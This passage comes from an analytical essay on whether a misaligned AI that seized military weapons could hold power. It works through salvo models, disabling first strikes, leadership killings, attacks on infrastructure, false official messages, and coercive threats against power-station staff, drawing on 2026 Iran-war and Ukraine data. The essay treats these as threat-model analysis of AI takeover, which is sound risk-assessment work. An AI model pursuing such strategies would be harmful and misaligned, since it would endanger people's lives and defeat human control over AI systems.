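Hughes's salvo equation assumes that a defence stops every missile until it runs out of capacity, after which every accurate missile hits. Real defences let some missiles through well before that, so a half-salvo would usually do some damage. Israel intercepted 90% to 93% of threatening missiles over the whole war, but only 83% after Iran switched to smaller waves, which should have been easier to stop. Iran was also using more advanced missiles and cluster munitions by then, which may explain the lower rate.

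Chance can also work against the captor. The salvo of 40 is exactly large enough, so if the defenders stopped 22 missiles instead of 20, one defender would survive to fire back. When Armstrong made accuracy and interception random, a force calculated to be just large enough was far from certain to win. To be confident of success, a captor would need to fire extra missiles, which it could not replace.

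### What the models leave out

Hughes warned against using such equations to predict battles. He cited a thesis by Thomas Beall that tested simple models on 14 naval battles from the two world wars. The models reproduced the results fairly well once Beall entered the hit rates and which ships had actually fired. Nobody knows this information before a battle, and Hughes thought a more detailed model would do no better without it.

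The figure of 1,200 disabled targets assumes that the captor sees each failure and strikes again, but it might not know which attacks had worked. If it spread 3,000 munitions evenly over the 1,200 targets without checking, each target would receive two or three, and about 975 would be disabled. If more than a fifth of the attacks went to decoys, the captor could not expect to disable all 1,200 even if it knew the result of every attack. Ynet reported that after weeks of bombing Iran, US officials were unsure how many of the launchers they had destroyed were real.

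Some targets are hard to find because they move or hide. Sources quoted in a CNN report carried by KQ2 said Iran's mobile launchers were hard to track because Iran had been able to fire from them and then move them. Mobility did not protect the launchers in June 2025, because each launch gave away a position and Israeli aircraft were overhead to attack it. A captor hunting moving targets this way would have to keep sensors and aircraft working over the area, since extra missiles would not help if it could not find the targets.

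Finding targets also takes time. After the tenth day in Iran, American forces slowed to between 300 and 500 targets a day, and CSIS suggests this was partly because they had worked through their original list. In the model, the captor makes 1,000 attacks a day and is assumed to know already where to aim all of them. An AI with access to military databases might start with a good list and extend it faster than human staff could, but it would still depend on what its sensors could detect.

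The models also leave out how opponents adapt. Russian refineries put up nets against drones, and Iran has been moving military facilities underground, according to Arab News' *Satellite images show major building work underway at Iranian military sites*. Most such changes take weeks or months, which is too slow to weaken a five-day burst of attacks, but they would matter more if the captor had to strike the same system again. The side whose force is shrinking can adapt too. Armstrong (2026) found that in the 2026 war, deaths per Iranian missile or drone did not fall after the first week, although Iran was firing far fewer of them.

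Finally, the examples assume that the captor fires first. In the ten-against-ten case, if the defenders have the same missiles and fire first, they disable all ten attackers before any of them can launch. *The Salvo Combat Model with a Sequential Exchange of Fire* (Armstrong, 2013) gives a less extreme example, in which four ships fight five of the same type. If both sides fire together, the smaller side loses all four ships. If the smaller side fires first, it destroys two of the five and loses only 1.33 ships, on average, when the survivors fire back. A captor could lose this advantage if people discovered the seizure before its first attack and still had weapons within reach.

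## A disabling first strike

The most ambitious use of a captor's first shot would be a disabling first strike, an attack meant to leave the opponent's armed forces unable to fight back effectively. If it worked, it would be a decisive action, and the captor would avoid the kind of air campaign that wore down Iran's launchers.

A disabling first strike depends on surprise, because forces on alert move, hide or shoot first. The attacker has to know where those forces are when it attacks, which is easy for a runway but hard for a truck. It also needs enough weapons to hit nearly everything at once, since any target left for the next day has time to disperse. The surviving forces must be too few or too disorganised to do serious damage in return.

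How many weapons a first strike can miss and still succeed depends on what those weapons can do. A country left with 20 of its 400 fighter jets will not win a war, but if it still has 20 nuclear missiles it could destroy 20 cities. Some attackers therefore try to kill the people who give the orders, hoping that the surviving weapons will then go unused.

### Forces caught at their bases

Israel came closest to complete success on the morning of June 5, 1967. It sent nearly all of its roughly 200 combat aircraft against Egypt's airfields and kept only about a dozen to defend its own airspace. The pilots arrived after the Egyptian dawn patrols had landed and found aircraft parked in the open, on bases that Israeli intelligence had studied for years. The first wave destroyed about 200 aircraft, and within a few hours Egypt had lost nearly 300 of its about 420 combat aircraft. Israel attacked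 the Jordanian and Syrian air forces later that day and lost 19 aircraft in all.

A captor would struggle to copy Israel's fast turnaround between missions. Israeli ground crews could refuel and rearm a jet in about ten minutes, so each aircraft flew several missions that day. An attacker whose ground crews had walked out could have flown little beyond the first wave, and about half of Egypt's air force would have survived.

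After the air strikes, Israel's army took territory over the next few days while Israeli aircraft controlled the skies. The Soviet Union then replaced most of Egypt's losses, Egypt built concrete shelters for the new aircraft, and in October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked. The strikes had disabled Egypt's air force only temporarily, but for long enough to let Israel's army win the war.

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 also gave Japan time. About 350 aircraft from six carriers sank or damaged all eight American battleships in port. But the American carriers were away, the attackers left the fuel tanks and repair yards almost untouched, and six of the battleships eventually returned to service. The attack still achieved its aim, which was to keep the US Pacific Fleet out of the way while Japan conquered Southeast Asia.

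Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had told Japan's prime minister in 1940 that he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence in the years after that. Six months after the attack, American aircraft sank four of the six carriers that had launched it at the Battle of Midway. Yamamoto's forecast resembles a usability window, except that he expected Japan to lose its advantage because American industry would outbuild it, whatever the condition of Japan's ships. An AI that seized weapons would face both problems, because its weapons would wear out while other countries built new ones.

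Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases on June 1, 2025 shows how much damage a few cheap weapons can do when launched close to their targets. The operation took about a year and a half to prepare. Ukraine said it used 117 small drones and hit 41 aircraft, including about a third of the cruise missile carriers at Russia's main bases. US officials put the number hit at about 20, with about ten destroyed. Russia's defence ministry admitted only that several aircraft had caught fire at two bases, and a deputy foreign minister said Russia would repair the damaged ones. Russia no longer builds the main types hit, so the losses will last. But even on Ukraine's figures, most of the bomber force survived, and five days later Russia fired dozens of air-launched cruise missiles at Ukraine.

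The American and Israeli attack on Iran in 2026 was far larger than any of these, but Iran retaliated within a day.

| Attack | Opening blow | When the opponent next fought back in strength |
|---|---|---|
| Israel on Egypt, June 1967 | Nearly 300 of about 420 combat aircraft in a few hours | Years later, with full-scale war in 1973 |
| Japan on the US Pacific Fleet, December 1941 | Eight battleships sunk or damaged, but no carriers | About six months later, at Midway |
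| Ukraine on Russian bombers, June 2025 | From about 10 destroyed (US officials) to 41 hit (Ukraine) | Five days later |
| United States and Israel on Iran, February 2026 | More than 1,750 targets in 24 hours | The same day |

### Iran's forces in 2026

In the first 24 hours, on February 28, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets from a list that their regional command had kept for years, and Israel struck more than 750 others, according to CSIS. Iran fired most heavily right after these strikes, when the shock should have been greatest. US Army investigators said the opening hours brought the most intense sustained aerial attack on American forces since the Second World War, according to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026). On the second day, an undetected drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. By the end of the fourth day, Iran had launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic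 missiles.

According to CSIS, Iran's drone launches had fallen by 83% and its missile launches by 90% after a week. If those drops are measured from the average of the first four days, Iran was still launching about 85 drones and a dozen missiles a day. By the sixteenth day, Israel reported that 70% of the missile launchers were out of action, but CSIS suggests that Iran may also have been saving its remaining munitions and exposing its launchers less often. An attacker watching the launch numbers fall could easily have overestimated how much it had destroyed.

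Much of Iran's missile and drone force survived, even though US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in 39 days by the time of the April ceasefire. Long War Journal's *How to assess America's 40 days of war against Iran* (2026) collects American and Israeli estimates from around that time, which suggest that between a third and more than half of the missiles survived, along with 20% to 50% of the launchers and up to half of the drones. Its writers work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that has long favoured a hard line on Iran, so they had little reason to play down the bombing's results.

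Iran's navy fared worst. General Caine said that US forces had sunk 90% of the regular fleet, including every major surface warship, and destroyed more than 95% of Iran's naval mines. Perhaps 200 mines remained, if a 2019 American estimate of the original stock is right. Half of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps's small attack boats also survived. The Corps is a separate force that runs most of Iran's missile programme.

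This was enough to restrict the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil before the war. Shipping companies will keep a tanker in port if there is even a small chance of losing the ship and its crew. An article in the *Iran War Series* (2026) from CIMSEC, a group that studies naval affairs, describes American warships shooting down almost everything Iran fired at them while the strait stayed in dispute. Most of the mobile missiles, drones and fast boats scattered along the coast had survived.

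Iran's remaining forces could not have beaten the US Navy, but they could still cause it trouble. An AI that had seized weapons and depended on moving fuel or parts by sea or road could have the same trouble with people who had lost all their large weapons but kept a few small ones.

Poor planning may explain part of the failure, however. Shuker and Milburn (2026), in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, cite two officials who thought the United States could probably have prevented the closure by putting naval forces in the strait from the start. Ewers and Tabatabai (2026), in *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy*, note that American analysts had rehearsed a closure for decades and blame the president's circle for disregarding them. An AI might not repeat that mistake. But guarding a strait requires supplying and maintaining forces for weeks or months, which an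 AI using seized weapons probably couldn't do.

### Killing the leaders

In the opening attack, Israel also struck several places in Tehran where it had found senior defence officials gathering, according to the IDF (2026). Israel says it killed 40 senior commanders within a minute, The Jerusalem Post reports. The strikes that day killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, as well as the defence minister, the armed forces' chief of staff and the commander of the Revolutionary Guard.

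This method suits an attacker with few weapons. Striking forty leaders in a handful of buildings takes far fewer bombs than striking an army, and if every unit waits for orders from those leaders, the strike could also disable forces that the attacker never found. In Iran, the units did not wait for orders, which Shuker and Milburn trace to the mosaic defence, a doctrine that the Revolutionary Guard formalised in 2005. It spreads command among local units so that they can keep fighting after a strike on the leadership.

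Iran also kept some central command. Caine said US forces had destroyed more than 2,000 command sites, yet on April 7 Iran hit a Saudi petrochemical complex and called the attack retaliation for strikes on its own petrochemical plants the day before. Long War Journal infers that someone in Iran could still learn what had been hit, pick a matching target and get an order through.

Iran quickly replaced the leaders it lost. Eight days after Khamenei's death, a clerical assembly chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him, according to Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026). The chief of staff who died in February had replaced a man whom Israel killed in June 2025. That earlier campaign killed more than two dozen commanders and nuclear scientists, according to CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program*, but Iran still fought a much longer war the next year.

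The killings also changed who governed Iran, but not as the attackers had hoped. *Decapitation strikes unlikely to topple Iran's regime* (Vatanka, 2026) reported in March that US intelligence expected a weakened but more hard-line government in which the Revolutionary Guard had more control. By July, a circle of former security officers had pushed most of the civilians aside, according to *Iran's new leadership is younger, savvier, ruthless, and even more hard-line* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *One Month In* (Australian Institute of International Affairs, 2026) adds that strikes on figures such as the security chief Ali Larijani removed the people best able to negotiate an end to the war. A captor that wanted a government to surrender would have to leave someone alive with the authority to order it.

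The leadership strikes did have some effect. CSIS thinks the confusion afterward may have contributed to the early drop in launches. The new supreme leader, injured in the attack that killed his father, has stayed in hiding and mostly passes his decisions through intermediaries, which makes governing more cumbersome. Even a few days of confusion could help an attacker whose own weapons would last only that long. But Iran fired most heavily in the days right after the strikes, so its forces cannot have been very confused.

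Iran is also a single case, and an unusually well-prepared one. Ewers and Tabatabai credit the regime's survival to overlapping military, clerical and civilian institutions built to keep it in power. A country where one person makes every important decision and has no agreed successor might do much worse. So might an army that had automated its command and removed the junior officers who would otherwise have taken over.

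### Iran in December 2026

The war continues. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in April and signed a memorandum in June, but American forces resumed their strikes in July after attacks on three commercial ships, according to Al-Monitor's *US strikes Iran after Hormuz attacks, Tehran threatens response* (2026). On December 4 Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until Washington met seven conditions. Shafaq News' *Iran's Rezaei rejects concessions on Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that they include compensation for war damage and a withdrawal of US forces from around Iran. The United States is blockading Iranian ports, and President Trump says he no longer needs a deal.

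Iran has not fully closed the Strait of Hormuz. International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone* cites a ship-tracking service that counted 5.4 crossings a day in late November, about 6% of normal. But the service counts only ships that broadcast their position, and the US military says it has protected more than 4,000 crossings in recent months. The consultancy Rystad Energy, cited in AVDD's *Strait of Hormuz SITREP*, estimates that oil flows from the region had nearly recovered by October and then fell by about 20% in early November. Attacks on tankers caused part of that drop, and trouble on a Saudi pipeline that bypasses the strait caused the rest.

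Iran can therefore make the passage dangerous and expensive but cannot stop it. Oil still costs well over 30% more than before the war, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*.

Iran has also been rebuilding. Hindustan Times' *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes* reports that American intelligence now estimates Iran has 1,500 to 2,500 missiles. Officials say Iran assembled many of the new missiles from components stored before the war. They have low confidence in the estimate, and one former CIA analyst warns that such counts can be very unreliable even with secret information. Gulf News' *Has Iran’s surviving missile arsenal changed Trump’s war calculations?* reports that US agencies also doubt more strikes would do much to change Iran's demands.

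The attack weakened Iran. It has lost most of its navy, its currency is at a record low and its missile factories work more slowly. But nine months later, the United States still needs a fleet in the area to contain what is left. If an AI had seized the American weapons and could fire only those already loaded, its attack would have been closer to the first day of this campaign than to all 39 days. On that first day, American forces struck roughly 8% of the targets they hit before the ceasefire.

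### Nuclear forces

Countries with nuclear weapons have spent decades preparing for a disabling strike. They keep second-strike forces, which are weapons built to survive a first strike so that the country can retaliate. Some sit in hardened silos, some move on trucks, and some are aboard submarines designed to stay hidden for months. Strategists call an attack on such weapons counterforce.

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have made the best-known case that counterforce could work. *The End of MAD?* (2006) modelled a surprise American attack on Russia's nuclear forces at peacetime readiness and found that it would probably destroy all of Russia's long-range weapons. *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) argued that arsenals survive because they are hardened, hidden or numerous, and that technology was eroding the first two protections. More accurate missiles can destroy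 silos, and better sensors can find missile trucks and submarines. It estimated that the chance of one warhead from an American submarine destroying a hardened silo rose from 9% in 1985 to 80% in 2017.

Even with an 80% chance of success per warhead, an attacker would struggle to destroy every silo in a large arsenal. Suppose an opponent has 100 silos and each shot succeeds or fails independently. Two warheads per silo give a 96% chance of destroying any particular silo, but only about a 2% chance (0.96^100) of destroying all 100. Three warheads per silo raise that to about 45%, so an attacker that used 300 warheads would still be more likely than not to leave at least one missile. Lieber and Press reply that an attacker can detect some missile failures early and send replacements, which would improve the odds.

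Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter, in *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (2016), doubted that the United States could keep a useful first-strike ability against China. China was adding mobile missiles and submarines, and it could respond to better American surveillance with countermeasures. Other critics objected that the 2006 model assumed surprise. In a real crisis, Russia would send trucks into the forests and submarines to sea, and it might launch its missiles on warning of an attack. That objection is weaker against an AI that seizes the weapons, since there might be no crisis until they stopped responding to human commands.

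Mobile launchers have a good record of surviving air attack. After the 1991 Gulf War, a US Air Force survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any of Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. In 2026, the forces attacking Iran had far better sensors, AI to help choose targets and control of much of the sky, but 20% to 50% of Iran's launchers may still have survived 39 days of bombing. At that rate, a nuclear force of 50 launchers would have 10 to 25 left.

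In his interview with Patel, Shulman suggested that AI might change this by interpreting sensor data well enough to find all of an opponent's missile submarines and the trucks that carry its mobile nuclear weapons, so that an attacker could strike them first. He was describing how an AI could quickly strengthen a human faction that sided with it, and he did not estimate how likely this was. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), by Austin Long and Brendan Green, offers some historical support, arguing that the United States tracked Soviet submarines during the Cold War much better than most outsiders believed.

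Better analysis could expose submarines very quickly if navies' microphones already record faint traces of them that nobody can pick out from the noise. But if a submarine leaves no trace on any sensor within range, better analysis will not find it, and someone would have to put new sensors in the water. In the early case, that would take people, ships and probably years.

Even after finding a submarine, the captor would need a weapon close enough to hit it before it moved away, and would need this for every submarine at about the same time. Britain and France each always keep at least one missile submarine at sea, and the United States keeps several. Truck-mounted launchers pose the same problem on land. If a launcher can drive at 40 kilometres an hour, then 15 minutes after the last sighting it could be anywhere on the roads within an area of about 300 square kilometres.

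An AI that had seized weapons might tolerate surviving nuclear forces instead of destroying them. Shulman argues that the threat of mutual destruction may deter a misaligned AI less than it deters a government, because the AI may not care whether particular copies of it survive. It would need only some surviving copies and the means to rebuild an industrial economy. He adds that a compact kit for rebuilding industry would require extremely advanced technology. In the early case no such kit exists, so even an AI with no fear of death would have a reason for caution, since a nuclear war could destroy the power stations and factories it needed to keep operating.

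The people holding those weapons would also have trouble using them, because a captor has no cities and its servers might be near their own cities. A submarine captain with orders to retaliate against a foreign government would have no obvious target. Ordinary bombs or a raid on the server farms would make more sense, so a captor might most need to disable the conventional forces within reach of its computers.

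### One captor against many states

The attackers in these cases chose one opponent, or a few neighbours at most. A captor that had taken over one country's automated forces would face the forces that country still controlled, and perhaps several other armed powers. If it had an 80% chance of disabling each of four powers, and the attempts were independent, its chance of disabling all four would be about 41%. It would lose surprise after the first attack if it struck them one at a time, but striking them together would divide its missiles, and defences that a single large salvo would overwhelm can stop a smaller one.

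Distance would make a disabling first strike harder. Israel's targets in 1967 were a short flight away, and Ukraine had to bring its drones close to the bases it attacked in advance. Most seized drones could not reach another continent. Some long-range missiles could, but a captor would run out of those first.

In some ways a captor would be better placed than any of these attackers. Israel had to destroy Egypt's aircraft, but a captor would already control many of the weapons that could have been used against it. It might be able to locate the remaining units through the military's own networks. It would not have to mobilise troops or move ships, which often gives warning of an attack. And if several countries had built their forces on related AI systems, as in Shulman's scenario where all the AIs coordinate, one seizure could disarm several of them without any fighting.

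The weapons the AI did not control would probably be older ones with human crews and few network connections. Military databases may also have less current information about where those weapons are, so the AI might have to search for the forces it knew least about.

A captor's opponents might not fight together, even if there are many of them. Ewers and Tabatabai note that Iran fired on all six Arab states of the Gulf on the first day of the war, yet a month later these countries were still mostly on the defensive. Shuker and Milburn report that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates later sent delegations to Tehran for Khamenei's funeral. Governments might also mistake a captor's attack for a rival state's and retaliate against the wrong country. That could help the captor by dividing its opponents, but it could also start the nuclear war that would ruin the captor's own supplies.

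A disabling strike is therefore most plausible within one country, if the captor has already seized most of that country's forces and the rest are few, nearby and easy to find. Israel carried out a comparable strike on Egypt in a morning. Disabling several nuclear powers at once is much less plausible, unless the seizure had already extended to their forces. Even complete success within one country would leave millions of people who could repair weapons, build new ones and cut the power to the captor's servers.

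## Destroying people's capacity to respond

A country that has lost its army can still beat an AI that seized its weapons if its people work out what happened and switch off the servers the AI runs on. To keep what it took, the AI might therefore have to destroy people's response capacity as well as their armed forces. Response capacity is people's combined ability to notice a takeover, decide what to do, organise, retake what they lost, repair the damage and rebuild.

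### What people would have to do

People can miss the threat even when nothing is broken, as in Shulman's scenario, where the monitoring reports still look good. Once the weapons start firing, everyone knows something is wrong, but they may blame a foreign government. They can't decide how to respond if the people with authority are dead, cut off or unable to agree. Iran got through the loss of its supreme leader partly because local commanders could already act without orders.

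A decision then has to reach the people who will carry it out. The International Energy Agency's *Energy System Resilience* describes how Ukraine coped when Russian attacks made its digital warning systems unreliable. Officials used sirens and broadcasts to battery-powered and hand-cranked radios instead, and local staff visited people without smartphones. These methods carry little detail. A misaligned AI with access to the remaining networks could also send false official messages, so people might not know which instructions to trust.

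Retaking control might need few people. A few dozen could shut down a server building if they knew which one it was and no working weapon guarded it. Repair takes trained crews and spare parts, and rebuilding takes factories, food and years of work.

Because these functions depend on one another, a captor that completely broke one of them could stall the rest. But a function is hard to break completely when many separate groups can perform it. If 1,000 towns each had a 1% chance of organising an effective response, and each succeeded or failed independently, the chance that all of them would fail would be about 0.004%. Real towns would not be independent, since the same dead phone network or false story could hold all of them back. The captor's chances would depend heavily on how many such weaknesses the towns shared.

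### Paralysis, lasting incapacity and extinction

People who argue about whether an AI could destroy humanity's ability to respond often have different amounts of damage in mind. The smallest is paralysis, in which people cannot organise a response for some weeks, although most are alive and still have their skills and much of their equipment. Sweden prepares for something like this. According to the IEA, Sweden's civil and military defence must be able to withstand serious disturbances for three months, and the government encourages households to prepare to manage for at least a week without state help.

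Lasting incapacity means that people survive but remain unable, for years or decades, to gather enough force or industry to challenge the AI. How much damage this takes depends on the AI's strength. An AI with a growing robot army could hold down a fairly healthy society, but one whose last drones had broken down would need people to be too badly off to send even a few dozen of them to a server building. An AI whose weapons degrade would therefore have to do more damage while they still worked.

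*Extinction of the human species* (2025), a scholarly review, distinguishes extinction, in which nobody survives, from an irrecoverable collapse that leaves some people alive, and from global catastrophes, only some of which would lead to extinction. A few weeks of paralysis in one country might not even count as a global catastrophe, yet it could be all that an AI with seized weapons needed if it had a way to use the time.

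### The RAND study of extinction

RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, in May 2025. As Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they started with the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They tried to disprove it by working out what each method of killing everyone would require and how many people it would leave alive. They studied only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

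Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone, even if an AI could launch all of the roughly 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach everyone. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all of the world's usable farmland. The team was less confident that anyone would survive its other two scenarios, engineered pandemics and deliberate heating of the climate.

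In all three scenarios, the team found that an AI would need four things:

1. The objective of causing extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as the means of launching nuclear weapons.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it and to keep its actions hidden for long enough.
4. The ability to survive and keep operating without people to maintain it.

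The team thinks an AI that lacked any one of these would fail. The fourth is the main obstacle for an AI that has seized weapons but still gets most of its supplies from people. Vermeer explains that the AI would have to keep operating after society began to collapse, because killing everyone would require further action against the survivors. Reaching scattered groups in remote places could take years of searching with working machines, which seized weapons that fail within weeks could not do.

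However, extinction is a very demanding test. Vermeer notes that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, so a war that killed everyone else would not count as extinction. But a few thousand scattered people could not run a national power grid or take back a guarded building. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND report also acknowledges that a collapse would leave survivors more exposed to the next disaster. The risk of extinction could therefore stay high even if enough people survived the first attack to rebuild the population.

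### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected, among other things, that the RAND team gave no reason why an AI much smarter than them would use only the three methods they examined. That is a fair criticism of a study of whether AI could cause extinction by any means, but it matters less for an AI that relies on seized weapons, because people already know roughly what those weapons can do.

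The Observatory's main objection is that those who seize power by force seldom kill everyone. They show enough strength, and disable enough of the resistance, that the rest give up. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, after which the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. That was roughly one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. An AI that had gained control this way could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time, if it wanted to. On this view, RAND tested for something far harder than what an AI would have to do to win.

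The Observatory is right that people can lose control long before they die out, but Rotterdam does not show that a short burst of force is enough to make them lose it. The German army was already fighting inside the Netherlands when the bombs fell, and it occupied the country for most of the next five years. The death count also leaves out the soldiers and civilians who died elsewhere in the campaign. The bombing did not destroy the Dutch capacity to respond, so it is better evidence for coercion than for destruction. Most of the country's roads, telephones and officials were still there the next morning, and its commanders surrendered because they thought more resistance was pointless.

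The argument that an AI could take its time also assumes that something keeps it in power after its weapons fail.

RAND's nuclear finding is good evidence that seized weapons would not cause extinction, but it provides little evidence about whether the survivors could fight back. The Observatory shows that a government may give in after losing very little. Neither examines whether a short attack could leave people unable to respond for years. The best evidence on that comes from places where people have had to repair heavy damage to systems they depend on.

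### Repairing Ukraine's power system

Russia has been trying to break Ukraine's electricity supply since 2022. According to the IEA, Ukraine's energy ministry counted 4,500 attacks on energy infrastructure in 2025, involving 1,800 missiles and 50,000 drones. That is about 140 missiles and drones a day on average, although air defences stopped many of them. The hypothetical AI with 3,000 seized munitions would have about as many as Russia used every three weeks.

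Ukraine's power stations had a capacity of about 37 gigawatts (GW) in February 2022, according to Jermalavičius, Rõigas and colleagues (2025), in *The Staying Power of Ukrainian Lights*. The IEA puts the losses in the first year of the war at 19 GW, including plants that Russia occupied. More attacks in spring 2024 brought capacity down to 12 GW, and Ukraine restored 3 GW before the following winter. In mid-January 2026, it had about 11 GW to meet a demand of 18 GW, and some areas, including Kyiv, went without power for 17 hours or more a day.

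Crews can often restore power to homes within days. In November 2026, repairs around Kyiv were taking four days while the strikes continued (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv*). The energy company DTEK restored power to nearly 8 million households that month, its highest monthly total of the war, according to UA.News' *DTEK Set a Record*. Nearly 4 million of those were in the Odesa region, which had fewer than 2.5 million inhabitants before the war, so the company must have counted many households more than once because they kept losing power.

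Power stations take much longer to restore. The Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026) reported in early March that Russia had damaged more than 9 GW of generating capacity since October and that workers had partly restored 3.5 GW. The restored total had passed 4 GW by early April (Kyrychenko, 2026). The EUISS, the European Union's institute for security studies, estimates that Ukraine restored only about 5 GW of more than 25 GW in two years. These totals understate the crews' work because Russia has attacked many plants again after their repair. Jermalavičius and colleagues cite one company that had restarted its thermal plants from nothing 41 times by August 2024.

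Homes can get power back before the power stations are repaired because the grid operator rations the remaining electricity. Once a crew reconnects a street, its residents get power for a few hours a day. A society can still do a great deal with that. Ukrainians endured 1,951 hours of outages in 2025, more than a fifth of the year, while their country kept fighting a major war.

*Racing against the next winter* (2026), by the Polish research centre OSW, concluded in April that Russia had again failed to paralyse Ukraine's power system but had significantly weakened it. In Euromaidan Press's *Lights on, economy limping* (2026), an analyst at the Ukrainian energy think tank DiXi Group said that recovery to pre-war conditions would take years. The damage has lasted for years, but so far it has not left Ukraine unable to respond.

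The situation has worsened again this winter. *Russia is trying to break Ukraine's power grid before winter* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that repeat strikes have been damaging equipment before crews can finish repairing it. *Fix it, get hit again* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that on December 4 the grid operator extended round-the-clock outages to most regions, and the energy minister accused Russia of striking repair crews. Unlike Russia, a captor would soon have to stop, and crews could then work without new strikes undoing their repairs. How quickly they would catch up depends on the daily rate of repair, as in the earlier calculation with 1,200 targets.

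### Why a captor might do better or worse than Russia

A captor might do more damage with the same number of munitions by using them all within a few days. Russia has spread its attacks over years, giving repair crews time to work between them. DiXi Group thinks repairs stop being enough once the damage passes a certain point. In Kyiv last winter, restoring power restored other services as long as the damage stayed below that point. Above it, pipes, generators and other ageing equipment broke down faster than people could repair them. If a sudden attack pushed several cities past that point at once, the harm might keep spreading after the attack ended.

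Recovery from a single disaster can be slow. Hurricane Maria cut off power to 1.6 million customers in Puerto Rico in 2017, and the IEA reports that full restoration took nearly a year. It took that long even though nobody was attacking the repair crews and the island could get help from the rest of the United States.

Ukraine has also had a lot of help. It imported 3.6 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity between December and February, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine has restored nearly half of the power generation Russia wiped out*. That is an average of about 1.7 GW, or roughly a quarter of the January shortfall. Jermalavičius and colleagues also credit foreign equipment and Ukraine's large spare capacity before the war. Its 37 GW was about twice what it needed in January 2026, though the war had by then reduced demand by closing many factories. A country with less spare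 capacity would run short sooner. If the captor attacked several countries at once, each might need the equipment it would otherwise have sent to its neighbours.

Skilled labour could also run short. UA.News' *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid* cites a report by Green Deal Ukraine, a research project, whose interviewees estimated that critical infrastructure sites had 25% to 30% fewer staff than they needed. Ukraine has this shortage despite trying for four years to keep its repair crews at work. More than 14,000 energy workers took part in last winter's repairs, and a country that had never faced such attacks might struggle to find and organise as many in the first week of them.

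However, people can adapt to attacks on their infrastructure. Attacks have damaged or destroyed more than half of Ukraine's large, centralised generating capacity but only 7% of its small, scattered sources, such as rooftop solar panels, which are harder to find and quicker to replace. DiXi Group found that storing standard spare parts in advance can cut restoration times from weeks to days. Most of these measures took months or years to put in place, so they would help most in a country that had adopted them before the AI seized the weapons.

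Russia has used far more munitions against Ukraine alone than an AI that seized weapons could expect to have ready, yet people there can still notice attacks, make decisions, communicate, fight and repair damage. This does not show that paralysis is impossible, because no one has tried to hit all of a country's essential systems at once with everything available and then stopped. A burst of conventional weapons could plausibly paralyse a country for days or weeks. Most seized arsenals probably could not cause lasting incapacity unless they included nuclear weapons or the damage spread much further than it has in Ukraine.

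### The captor's dilemma

An AI that destroyed people's capacity to respond would also destroy things it needs, because its servers and weapons depend on many of the same power stations, roads and networks that people would use to organise against it. RAND noted this problem in its pandemic scenario, writing that if enough people died, the infrastructure that AI now depends on would "almost certainly shut down".

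People can also tolerate interruptions that would stop a computer. Residents of Kyiv lived through days with only a few hours of electricity, though their health and comfort suffered greatly. A data center that loses grid power has to run on batteries or generators, and someone has to keep bringing fuel for the generators.

The captor could try to spare the parts of the system it uses. It might need only a small share of a country's electricity, and it might have copies of itself running abroad. But the power stations it spared would still need workers, who could turn them off or use the electricity themselves. An area that kept its power during a blackout would also give people a good idea of where to look for the servers.

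The more damage the captor wants to do, the more serious the dilemma becomes. It might get through two weeks of paralysis on stored fuel, and some kinds of paralysis would barely harm it. If false messages convinced governments that a foreign rival had attacked them, people would fail to notice the real problem while every power station kept running. To cause lasting incapacity, the captor would have to wreck the industries that make its own spare parts. In the early case, human extinction would probably destroy the captor too, unless it had first found another way to sustain itself.

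Cutting power to the AI's servers might also cut it to hospitals and water pumps, so a government might hesitate for days while the seized weapons still worked. The AI could take advantage of that delay. Because it needs the power stations and their crews, it may have more to gain from threatening them than from destroying them.

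## Coercion before the weapons degrade

If a captor threatens a power station without firing, the station can keep running and the captor still has the missile. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished taking what you want by force from making someone give it to you. Force has to be used to work, but a threat works best when nobody has to carry it out, because the target gives in to avoid harm that has not happened yet.

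Threats can also get things that force cannot. Schelling wrote that force alone can drag a horse to water but cannot make it drink. An AI could blow up a refinery with seized weapons, but it would need threats, payment or persuasion to get the staff to run it.

The Dutch surrender of May 1940 was partly a response to a threat. After bombing Rotterdam, the Germans warned that Utrecht would be next, and the Dutch commander had no way to stop them. The threat was enough, and the Germans did not have to bomb Utrecht. They had the aircraft to do it that week or a month later, so the Dutch had nothing to gain by waiting. People threatened by an AI whose seized weapons work only briefly might gain a lot by stalling until the weapons fail.

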